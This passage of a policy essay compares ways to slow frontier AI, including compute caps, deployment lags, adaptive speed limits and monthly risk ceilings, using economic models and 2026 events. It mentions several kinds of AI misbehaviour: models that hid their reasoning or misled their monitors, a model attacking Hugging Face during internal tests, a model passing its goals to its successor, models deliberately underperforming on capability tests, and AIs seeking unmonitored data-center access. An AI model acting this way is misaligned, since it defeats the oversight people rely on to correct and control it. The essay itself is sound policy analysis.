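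In September, Amodei hoped pacing might gain an extra year or two. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of a year. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) ridicules the 14-day version. If six more generations of Claude lie ahead, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days. But Lifland called the wait non-negligible, partly because it gives the company practice. That is a fair defense of the wait as an experiment, but anyone who wants months of safety margin would need a much longer one.

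### How deep the slowdown should be, and where to concentrate it

A far stronger proposal would spread as much progress as AI made in 2025 over five to ten years. At a fifth of the 2025 speed, the 7.3 months of testing and decision delays estimated earlier would use up only as much of the safety margin as about a month and a half at full speed. Errors in forecasting the threshold would matter less for the same reason, at least when measured in capability.

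Regulators would find it hard to make research five to ten times slower by limiting its share of compute. In Gan's model, making research five times slower requires cutting its compute by a factor of 25, and making it ten times slower requires a factor of 100. The research share would have to fall from 50 percent to between 0.5 and 2 percent, and then to a quarter of the previous year's share each year to offset the growth in total compute. An auditing error of 6 percent would be several times larger than the whole allowance. A slowdown this large would probably require capping the total amount of research compute, and it would last far longer than one country's lead allows.

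If time is scarce, it may be better to use it when it helps most. The AI Futures Project criticizes fixed shares because they add most of their time at low capability levels. It wants most of the slowing to happen in a critical window late in takeoff, when haste is riskier and smarter AIs can help. On this view, the nine months that the compute limit adds in the first quarter of the capability range are mostly wasted.

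Gan's results are a serious objection to favoring the late window, because that is when existing models do the most harm per month. His age limit adds time late and achieves much less than his compute limit, even when 25 percent of compute goes to safety under both. The case for the late window improves if safety research becomes more productive as AI advances. When productivity triples over takeoff, the age limit lowers risk by 19 points instead of 7, but the minimum shares still lower it by 63. Favoring the late window requires believing that the productivity of safety research rises much more steeply than that, or that companies can study dangerous models without exposing anyone to them. The second condition might be easier to meet, for instance by confining the newest models while researchers work on them.

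Concentrating the slowdown also brings back the risk of mistiming it was meant to address, because somebody has to recognize when the window opens. An age limit partly avoids this by tightening automatically, and a compute cap takes effect at once. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the cap on its own to be similar to the age limit or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. They think the difference is small enough that if one is much easier to pass into law, its supporters should push for it.

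## Slowing deployment instead of development

A government could also let companies build stronger models at full speed but limit how people use them. It might restrict a new model to vetted organizations, forbid some uses, or open one industry at a time. Regulators can loosen or tighten such limits quickly, so an error in timing is easier to correct than with a halt to development. But limits on customers do little about dangers that arise while a company builds and tests a model or uses it internally.

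### Why adoption should start slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster eventually reveals this, and every sector still using the technology suffers damage from then on. Some sectors can switch back, but others cannot.

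A planner who wants the best outcome for society opens a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector gets stuck),

where μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In the economists' example, μ starts at 20 percent and a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. If none has happened, μ falls to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

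The planner therefore opens the least dangerous sectors first. Adoption later speeds up because expected damage is proportional to μ. Once μ is small, halving it roughly doubles the damage the planner will risk, so each halving opens a larger group of sectors than the last.

Private firms adopt the new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it could do. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and firms bear only the square root of that multiple. If the damage is four times the sector's output, they bear twice the output, or half the damage. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table, calculated from Acemoglu and Lensman's formulas, shows the share of sectors using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

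| Year | Best share if the technology improves 2.6% a year | Share firms choose | Best share if it improves 3.8% a year | Share firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The more promising technology gets a small head start, but after about year 22 it should spread more slowly than the less promising one. Its damage grows with its abilities, so getting stuck with it is worse. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so delaying it a few years loses relatively little. This holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster.

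Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which might be among the first to adopt the technology. A uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order. A separate tax for each sector could correct the order, but might have to be very high. In the slower-growing example, a sector whose damage is four times its output would start with a tax of 71 percent of output, falling to 12 percent by year 40.

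Regulators may not know enough to set such taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and bars other sectors from using it until a set date. They show that some version of the sandbox is always better than no regulation, as long as firms bear less than the full damage they cause. The European Union's AI Act, as first proposed, similarly set stricter rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement.

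The 40 to 60 years in the example are not a recommendation for AI. The new technology there starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost no benefit at first. The length of the wait also depends heavily on the pace of learning. If a harmful technology caused a disaster after two years on average instead of 20, the formulas would give full adoption after about 11 years instead of 43 in the slower-growing case.

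Two other assumptions matter more for AI policy. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the technology improves at the same rate no matter how few sectors use it, and that it does no harm unless it is used. Their case for slowing deployment while development continues therefore depends on the assumption that development is safe.

### When people can learn only by using AI

They also assume that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this is wrong for many harms. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he argues that regulators may have reason to speed up adoption if they can discover a harm only through real use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of this argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers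 as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

The model, which Gans (2024) set out in a draft of the article, has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use the planner allows. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful AI does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. With no way to learn whether AI is harmful, the planner would allow use only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent.

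Now suppose the chance of harm is 35 percent. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4, but people also learn from it whether AI is harmful. They keep using AI if it is safe and stop if it is not. Since the chance that it is safe is 65 percent, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which more than makes up for the loss in the first. With learning, full use is worthwhile up to a 39 percent chance of harm.

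This argument becomes much weaker if people cannot stop using AI. At a 20 percent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would allow full use, but one who expects to learn allows only about 69 percent of it, to limit how much of the economy could get stuck. At 27 percent, the planner allows about 45 percent of full use instead of none. Above about 28.5 percent, the planner allows none. Gans compares the effect of learning in each case with a world where nobody can learn:

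| How regulators learn | If people can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and some pessimists adopt faster |
| In a laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

An optimist here is someone who would allow AI even without learning anything more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model.

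Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument gives little support for accepting even a small chance of catastrophe to learn from it, partly because a catastrophe might leave nobody able to use the lesson. Also, if the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm only from 0.1 to 0.19 percent.

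In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments that can expose harms while they can still be limited. Staged release, in which a company gives a model to a few users before everyone else, is one such experiment. This advice is more cautious than a call for faster adoption.

### What staged access revealed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because its abilities had increased so much. It gave the model to a limited group of partners so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

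Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and which volunteers often repair. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 suspected flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as rated.

By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The count of fixes was probably too low, because some had gone unannounced and most maintainers still had time left in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public. Even so, the limited release showed that defenders could now find flaws much faster than they could repair them. Laboratory tests of the model could not easily have shown this, because the delay came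 from the maintainers' repair work.

A designer could use that finding to decide how long the limited stage should last, for example until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws. Anthropic instead made general release depend on its own safeguards. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models of this kind. Eighteen days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive areas of biology. Approved users received Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer restrictions.

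This arrangement limits what each user may do with the model instead of withholding it entirely, so most people can benefit from it early. But the arrangement depends on safeguards that nobody can fully test in advance. A flaw Anthropic reported in late April would still have been within its 90 days when Fable came out, so if the safeguards failed, attackers could look for many flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

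The US government soon doubted that the safeguards would hold. Researchers at Amazon used Fable 5 to get information on carrying out a cyberattack, though Anthropic argued that other available models could have provided it too. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

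Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. General access returned the next day. Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

The suspension showed that a company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, the chance of getting stuck was close to zero, at least for a model only three days old. That chance would be higher once hospitals or banks depended on the model, and withdrawal would be impossible if the company had published the weights. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, because there was no way to tell them apart. Regulators who expect to restrict some users therefore need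 identity checks in place before the release.

### Models that stay inside the company

Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A few weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI was testing the models itself, so no limit on its customers would have prevented the attack.

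By November, people inside the companies were debating this gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

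Some staff thought the problems had technical solutions, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third option was to keep future frontier models inside the company and offer outsiders only specific products built on them, such as ones for science or mathematics. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson went further, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. Outsiders cannot check the anonymous accounts of how badly the models behaved. But Anthropic would benefit from saying that unreleased models are harmless, so its admission to the contrary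 deserves some weight.

A company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to build the next one, and may even have more computing power to do so. If a ban on serving customers led the company in Gan's takeoff scenario to move all its compute into capability research, then by his equations research would become about 1.4 times as fast, and takeoff would last 14.6 months instead of 18.

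The company would also lose revenue, which would make it harder to buy more chips. But its compute growth would have to slow from doubling every six months to doubling about every 13 months before takeoff was back to 18 months. A limit on deployment could therefore speed up development unless regulators also limited research compute. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because real companies could still sell older models.

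Keeping models internal may also slow safety research, which in Gan's model depends partly on observing deployed AI systems. A company can study a model that only its staff use, but it will miss problems that appear only when millions of people use the model in unexpected ways. Independent researchers would learn even less, and a government that tracked only public models could badly misjudge how close AI was to a threshold.

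Regulators could close part of the gap by requiring the same safety review before companies use a model internally as before they sell it. The AI Futures Project's minimum age for models used in AI research goes further because it restricts the internal use most likely to speed up development. Neither rule would make it safe to train or test a model that might break out of its test environment.

### Which risks a limit on deployment reduces

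The table assumes that a government limits public access and leaves training and internal use alone.

| Risk | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|
| Customers use the model for cyberattacks or weapons | Falls, as long as the checks on users and the safeguards work |
| The economy comes to depend on a harmful technology | Falls, because fewer people have to switch back |
| Wide use causes harms that tests did not reveal | Falls at first, but regulators learn about the harms later |
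| A thief steals the weights | Almost unchanged, because the company still stores them |
| The model escapes or attacks others during internal tests | Unchanged |
| A model with a hidden fault helps train its successor | Unchanged |
| AI speeds up research until safeguards fall behind | Unchanged, or worse if compute moves from customers to research |
| A company gains power from AI that nobody else has | Probably worse |

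Limiting deployment is a good hedge when the main worry is misuse or a disruption that society needs time to absorb. For misuse, regulators can base the trigger on a test of what the model would help a customer do. If they set the threshold too low, they can widen access within weeks. If the main worry is losing control of AI or a sudden acceleration of research, the trigger has to apply before the company starts using the model itself, and in some cases before it finishes training.

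## Limits that adjust as evidence arrives

A start date, trigger score or compute share written into law can quickly go out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Those rules do not count the compute a model uses to answer questions, which developers can now increase to make the model more capable.

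Regulators can instead decide in advance how evidence will change a limit, and leave the dates open. This works only if the evidence arrives in time and somebody can interpret it.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, consider a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, by developing or deploying it. The technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. People learn more as time passes and as the firm scales up, but the firm can never reduce the scale.

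An example much simpler than their model illustrates the choice. There are two periods. With probability 0.8, the technology is good and brings a benefit of 1 per period at full scale. Otherwise, it does harm of 3 per period at full scale. Running it at half scale halves the benefit or harm. The regulator chooses a scale for the first period and can raise it in the second, but cannot lower it.

Full use from the start yields 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 in each period, or 0.4 in total. Now suppose everyone knows by the second period whether the technology is good, even if no one has used it. Allowing no use at first yields 0 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, when the regulator allows full use only if the technology is good. Starting at half scale yields 0.1 in the first period and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 in the second, because a bad technology stays at half scale, for a total of 0.6.

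If people can learn the truth only by using the technology, a regulator who stops its use in the first period knows no more in the second. The best remaining choice is full use, which is worth 0.2.

| Scale in the first period | Waiting reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full | 0.4 | 0.4 |

So stopping is the best choice in one case and the worst in the other, even though the odds and stakes are the same. A regulator who doesn't know which case applies should prefer half scale unless the chance that waiting reveals the truth is above two thirds.

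The best first step is the smallest one that reveals what people need to know, which may be less than half scale. If use at a tenth of full scale were enough to reveal the truth, it would yield 0.76. But full use is better than half scale if half scale has less than a one-in-three chance of revealing the truth and waiting reveals nothing.

These results also depend on the harm being tolerable for a while. If a bad technology does harm of 10 per period instead of 3, allowing no use in the first period is the best of the three options in both cases.

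### The adaptive speed limit

Suppose the firm receives the whole benefit but bears only a third of the harm. Even when waiting would reveal the truth, it expects 1.2 from full use and 0.8 from waiting, so it chooses full use. Society then gets 0.4 instead of 0.8.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. The regulator works out how it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence, then sets the cap to follow that path, adjusting it as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm chooses freely and pays nothing. In the example, the first-period cap is zero if waiting reveals the truth, and half scale if the truth emerges only through using the technology.

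Their first theorem is that this speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned privately or exactly how its interests differ from society's. For any other combination of caps, taxes and subsidies, there is some possible firm with which society does no better than that guarantee.

The proof starts with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. No rule can then do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path's value. The harder part is to show that a better-informed firm never makes things worse under the speed limit. The firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, and because it is more willing to gamble than society, any news bad enough to slow it down would be a reason for society to slow down too.

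Private knowledge can even help. Suppose the first-period cap is half scale and the firm's own tests immediately show whether the technology is good or bad. The firm doesn't use a bad technology, and it uses a good one at half scale and then at full scale. Society gains 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 on average, twice as much as without the tests.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where changing the rest of the rule would be at least as good with every possible firm and better with some. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee, apart from versions with payments that don't affect anyone's choices.

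A regulator could reward the firm for scaling up all the way to the cap, and the worst-case guarantee could be just as good. But the regulator would later do better to cancel the reward, because without it the firm would sometimes stop early after bad news. A speed limit gives the regulator no such reason to break a promise, which is useful when a government cannot bind its successors.

Both theorems assume the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm may take a larger share of the gains or bear a smaller share of the harm, but it must not profit from a technology that hurts society. They also assume the regulator can observe the scale and enforce the cap completely.

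The guarantee protects a regulator who knows little about the firm, but only partly protects one who knows little about the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator knows how likely the technology is to be bad, how much harm it would do and how the regulator's own evidence will arrive. People disagree about all three for AI. The regulator in the example who cannot tell whether waiting or using the technology will reveal the truth still has to guess. Their model also has no foreign rival, so waiting delays benefits but never makes a country lose its lead.

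They add that their results still hold if extra time lets people fix a bad technology, provided that fixing it is no easier at a larger scale. Suppose, in the example, that people can learn whether the technology is bad only by using it, and that researchers can fix a bad technology only before anyone uses it. Stopping for a period is then better than using the technology at half scale if researchers have a more than even chance of fixing it. So a pause can be worthwhile even if regulators learn nothing about the danger during it, if safety research is productive enough.

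Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they called the 2023 open letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and building it had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face the next month weakened the first reason but supported the second, since people would not have learned how such models could behave if OpenAI had not built them.

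### A cap on monthly risk

A speed limit on capability or compute restricts danger only indirectly. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the danger itself. Each frontier company would have to keep the existential risk it creates below about 1 percent a month. In the group's example, this risk is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

A company could meet this cap by slowing down, withdrawing a model that had tried to pass its own goals to its successor, monitoring its AIs more closely, or using a safer design that was ten times less efficient. It could speed up when it had strong evidence that the next step was safe. The group considers the cap its best proposal if done well, and one of the hardest to carry out.

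As an easier intermediate step, the government could measure AI capabilities regularly and adjust companies' compute shares in response, without anyone having to estimate the chance of a takeover. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests to avoid tighter limits, but the group thinks inspectors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research.

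The 1 percent figure comes from the group's example of a 40 percent takeover risk, or a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing this among three companies over 18 months gives about 0.0095 per company per month, or roughly 1 percent. In practice, the group would allow a higher monthly risk late in takeoff, because the early months should be safer.

A monthly cap on risk limits total risk only if the number of months is also limited. Three companies that each carry a 1 percent risk per month create a total risk of about 42 percent over 18 months. If they slow down to stay within the cap and takeoff lasts 30 months, the total can reach 59 percent.

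The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a 1 percent risk per month is enormous. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly risk, and the disaster would be far worse. The group fears that keeping the risk even this low might be hard during takeoff. Companies might need plans for a model that turns out much stronger than expected, or for AIs that try to get unmonitored access to a data center, and assessors would have to believe that the companies would follow those plans.

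### Who would estimate the risk, and how that could fail

The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access that company employees have. Each would estimate the risk for a coming period, because correcting a limit after an irreversible disaster would be too late. The government would then average their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

Suppose three equally weighted assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent. The average is 1.2 percent, so the company must reduce its risk, even though two of the three think it is well within the cap. If the company persuades the third assessor to lower their estimate to 2 percent, the average falls to 0.9 percent and the company can carry on. The decision may therefore depend on one person's answer to a question that has no agreed method for answering it, and companies would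 have a strong incentive to pressure that person.

Experience would do little to show which assessor was right. If the true risk is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without catastrophe is 89 percent, and at 3 percent a month it is still 69 percent. A year without catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a company has kept to the cap. Near misses and safety incidents would be more informative, but somebody would have to judge how close each one came to a catastrophe.

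The necessary institutions are still immature. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described outside assessment as voluntary, limited to a few developers and dependent on their goodwill. A small number of specialized private groups and government agencies did most of the work. METR has since had much deeper access at Anthropic, but the AI Futures Project noted in August that METR's risk assessment gave no numerical estimates, which a cap would require. METR's reviews have also come too late to inform a monthly limit.

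Companies tell assessors little about how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they state, for every risk, the numerical probability and severity of harm they will accept. All of them scored zero. On an easier test, which required a numerical probability but let companies describe the harm in words, the best score was 10 percent.

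Assessors would also have to agree on what they are estimating. An AI takeover would probably happen in steps. If assessors count it as a takeover only once a billion people have died, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to shut down the company's own data center, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

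The AI Futures Project also warns that a government could use risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased. A compute limit applies equally to every company, and cheating is easier to recognize. The group worries that a monthly cap would reward companies for staying safe in the short term without encouraging alignment research that takes years to pay off.

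These are good reasons not to rely on a risk cap at first. Assessors could begin by publishing estimates with no legal force, which would show how much they disagree and how quickly they can work.

### How much delay a risk ceiling can cause

Even with perfect estimates, nobody knows how long companies would need to satisfy a risk cap. Gan examines this problem in his takeoff scenario by capping the combined monthly hazard from three companies at 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent each. Development continues at full speed until the hazard reaches the cap in month 13.1. Development then slows just enough to keep the hazard at the cap, and the compute this frees goes to safety research.

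At the fitted productivity of safety research, this delays AI by 12 months, which uses the whole lead over a rival. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 64.5 percent, because the hazard stays at the ceiling for about 17 months. If research is less productive, development has to slow much more:

| Productivity of safety research | Delay | Risk with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 64.5% |
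| Half | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% |

In the lower rows, the ceiling leaves more risk than the 75 percent under no rule, because a lower hazard lasting years can add up to more danger than a high one lasting a few months. These figures again use hazards rescaled to a 75 percent full-speed risk. Without the rescaling, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent but takes 33 months. With or without rescaling, the ceiling uses more than twice the available lead when productivity is half the fitted value.

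A ceiling fixes the monthly hazard, but the length of the delay then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Fixed compute shares set the dates in advance, so the uncertainty about research affects the hazard instead. A regulator who chooses a ceiling therefore risks losing more of the country's lead if the research is less productive than expected.

### Combining the ceiling with a deadline

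Gan therefore adds a deadline, which requires AI to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline applies to every level because a rival could overtake at any of them. He then asks how productive safety research must be for a regulator to promise both the ceiling and the deadline.

Without any safety knowledge, the final AI model in his scenario has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 for the delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30 = 0.57 of the fitted value, there is not enough time.

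No rule can avoid this limit, because changing the date of a pause or replacing it with a slowdown doesn't let researchers learn faster than they would with all the compute. If regulators cannot rule out productivity below 0.57, they cannot guarantee both promises.

Passing this test is not enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan constructs a policy that leaves some, which he calls *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety research. Its total compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest goes to safety research until takeoff ends.

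Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the fitted value. The policy needs more than 0.57 partly because development uses some compute, but mainly because the company must also keep the step hazard of advancing to the final model below the ceiling. Nobody knows whether another policy could succeed between 0.57 and 0.69.

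The risk is low, but customers get no service for 30 months, a loss that few companies could survive without help. If safety research receives only its usual 5 percent of compute once development resumes, the policy requires productivity of 1.08, which is above the fitted value.

The gap between what is impossible and what Gan can show to be possible also depends on his other assumptions:

| Version of the scenario | No rule can keep both promises below | Learn-then-replay keeps both from |
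|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early safety knowledge loses its value | 0.49 | 1.07 |

All these values are relative to the fitted productivity in that version, and the 36-month version has a slightly stricter ceiling. Gan gets the same 0.57 and 0.69 when he starts from a risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75 percent, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion.

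The last row is the most troubling for a regulator because learn-then-replay fails if half of the early knowledge fades, even when safety research is as productive as Gan expects. A better policy might exist, but a regulator would need evidence on how well today's safety methods work on stronger models before making a firm promise.

When the two promises conflict, one has to be relaxed. At half the fitted productivity, Gan's formulas imply that either the ceiling would have to rise from 0.0492 to at least 0.082 a month, or the permitted delay from 12 months to at least 16.4. It would be better to decide in advance which limit to relax, and by how much, than to argue about it when a company is about to exceed the ceiling and a rival is close behind.

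Gan also finds a fixed division of compute that meets two much looser limits, a delay below 12 months and a monthly hazard below 0.50, in all ten versions of his model, including one with a quarter of the fitted productivity. It gives about 8 percent of compute to capability research, 50 percent to safety and the rest to customers. The hazard limit is ten times his original one, and a month at 0.50 would carry a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, so the limit itself offers little protection. However, this division of compute does lower the total risk in every version.

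### When a pause can start too early

A deadline also limits how long a pause can last, and a short pause may have to begin within a particular window. Gan shows this with a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety, after which development follows its original path a year late. In the version he uses, safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, and half of early knowledge loses its value.

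To respect a ceiling, the pause must begin before the hazard first exceeds it. The model that remains in use must also be safe enough to keep the hazard below the ceiling, and researchers must learn enough in 12 months to keep it there for the rest of takeoff. The table shows which starting dates meet all three conditions.

| Monthly ceiling | Length needed if the pause starts at once | Starting dates that work for a 12-month pause | Best of these dates | Risk left |
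|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | None | – | – |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 32% |
| 0.30 | 16 months | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | Any time up to month 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 27% |

With a ceiling of 0.15, the pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. After month 15.8, the hazard has already passed the ceiling. If the pause begins before month 13.5, safety research is still relatively unproductive, and much of what people learn loses its value before the most dangerous models arrive. A longer pause would solve this, but the deadline rules it out.

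The window is 2.3 months wide, so a regulator who aimed for the middle and missed by two months in either direction would break the promise. At a ceiling of 0.30, the window is more than eight months wide, and the same error would not break it. A stricter ceiling requires more accurate timing, and below a certain level no date works.

But a pause that comes too early to keep the monthly hazard under the ceiling can still be safer overall. An immediate pause leaves a total risk of 30 percent, slightly less than the 32 percent left by the best pause that stays under the 0.15 ceiling. The immediate pause gives more protection in the months before the end of takeoff, though its hazard exceeds the ceiling near the end. A regulator who strictly enforced the ceiling would have to reject the immediate pause for a later one with a higher chance of catastrophe.

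The early limit also disappears under Gan's basic assumptions, which leave out these two changes to safety research. By his formulas, a pause starting at any time up to month 15.8 would stay within the 0.15 ceiling. Someone who argues that a pause would come too early therefore has to show that the pause could not last longer, and that either its lessons would fade or later research would be much more productive.

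Gan suggests limiting cumulative hazard as an alternative to the monthly ceiling. A limit of 0.37, which corresponds to a total risk of about 31 percent, would allow the immediate pause but rule out the one at month 13.5. Regulators would still need to know how productive safety research is, and assessors would have to estimate the danger of AI models that do not yet exist.

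## Counting the progress given up

Each month of delay added as a safety margin makes customers wait longer for better AI services, and if advanced AI would cure diseases, some patients die before the cures arrive. Gan measures the lost services, and Bostrom measures the lost years of life. Their estimates of the losses from the same delay differ widely, partly because Gan looks five years ahead and Bostrom looks 1,400 years ahead.

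### What customers lose

In Gan's takeoff scenario, the value of a month's services is the square root of their quality times the compute that serves customers. Quality rises tenfold during takeoff, so the same compute eventually provides services worth about 3.2 times as much. He adds up the monthly values, discounted at 3 percent a year, and compares the total with that of a company at full speed. The total falls when safety research takes compute from customers or when better models arrive late.

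The table prices three versions of learn-then-replay, the policy of doing only safety research at first and then repeating the original development path late.

| Version | Safety productivity needed to keep both promises (fitted value = 1) | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Risk left at the fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
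| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

A regulator who can rely on the fitted value can choose the version that reduces customers' services least instead of the strictest one, in the first row. That version gives customers 39 percent of compute once development resumes. Good evidence about safety research would therefore save customers about nine percent of five years' services, though that version also leaves more risk.

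The strictest version leaves customers without service for 30 months. They lose 100 percent of the progress available at full speed over two years, but only 13 percent over five, because compute keeps doubling every six months. By Gan's formulas, the fifth year alone provides 52 percent of the five-year total at full speed. The loss would be 62 percent over three years and 0.4 percent over ten, but the ten-year figure assumes that compute grows a millionfold. If compute stopped growing at month 30, the five-year loss would be 29 percent. A company without revenue for 30 months would struggle to keep buying chips, so 13 percent is probably too low. In the version with a 36-month takeoff, customers wait 48 months and lose 43 percent.

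The loss from a one-month delay is more useful for choosing a margin. If customers keep their usual share of compute but every improvement in quality arrives a month late, the same formulas give a loss of 0.35 percent of five-year value, or 4.8 percent of two-year value.

### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or five million a month. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, and compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, their death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they have about 1,400 years left. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

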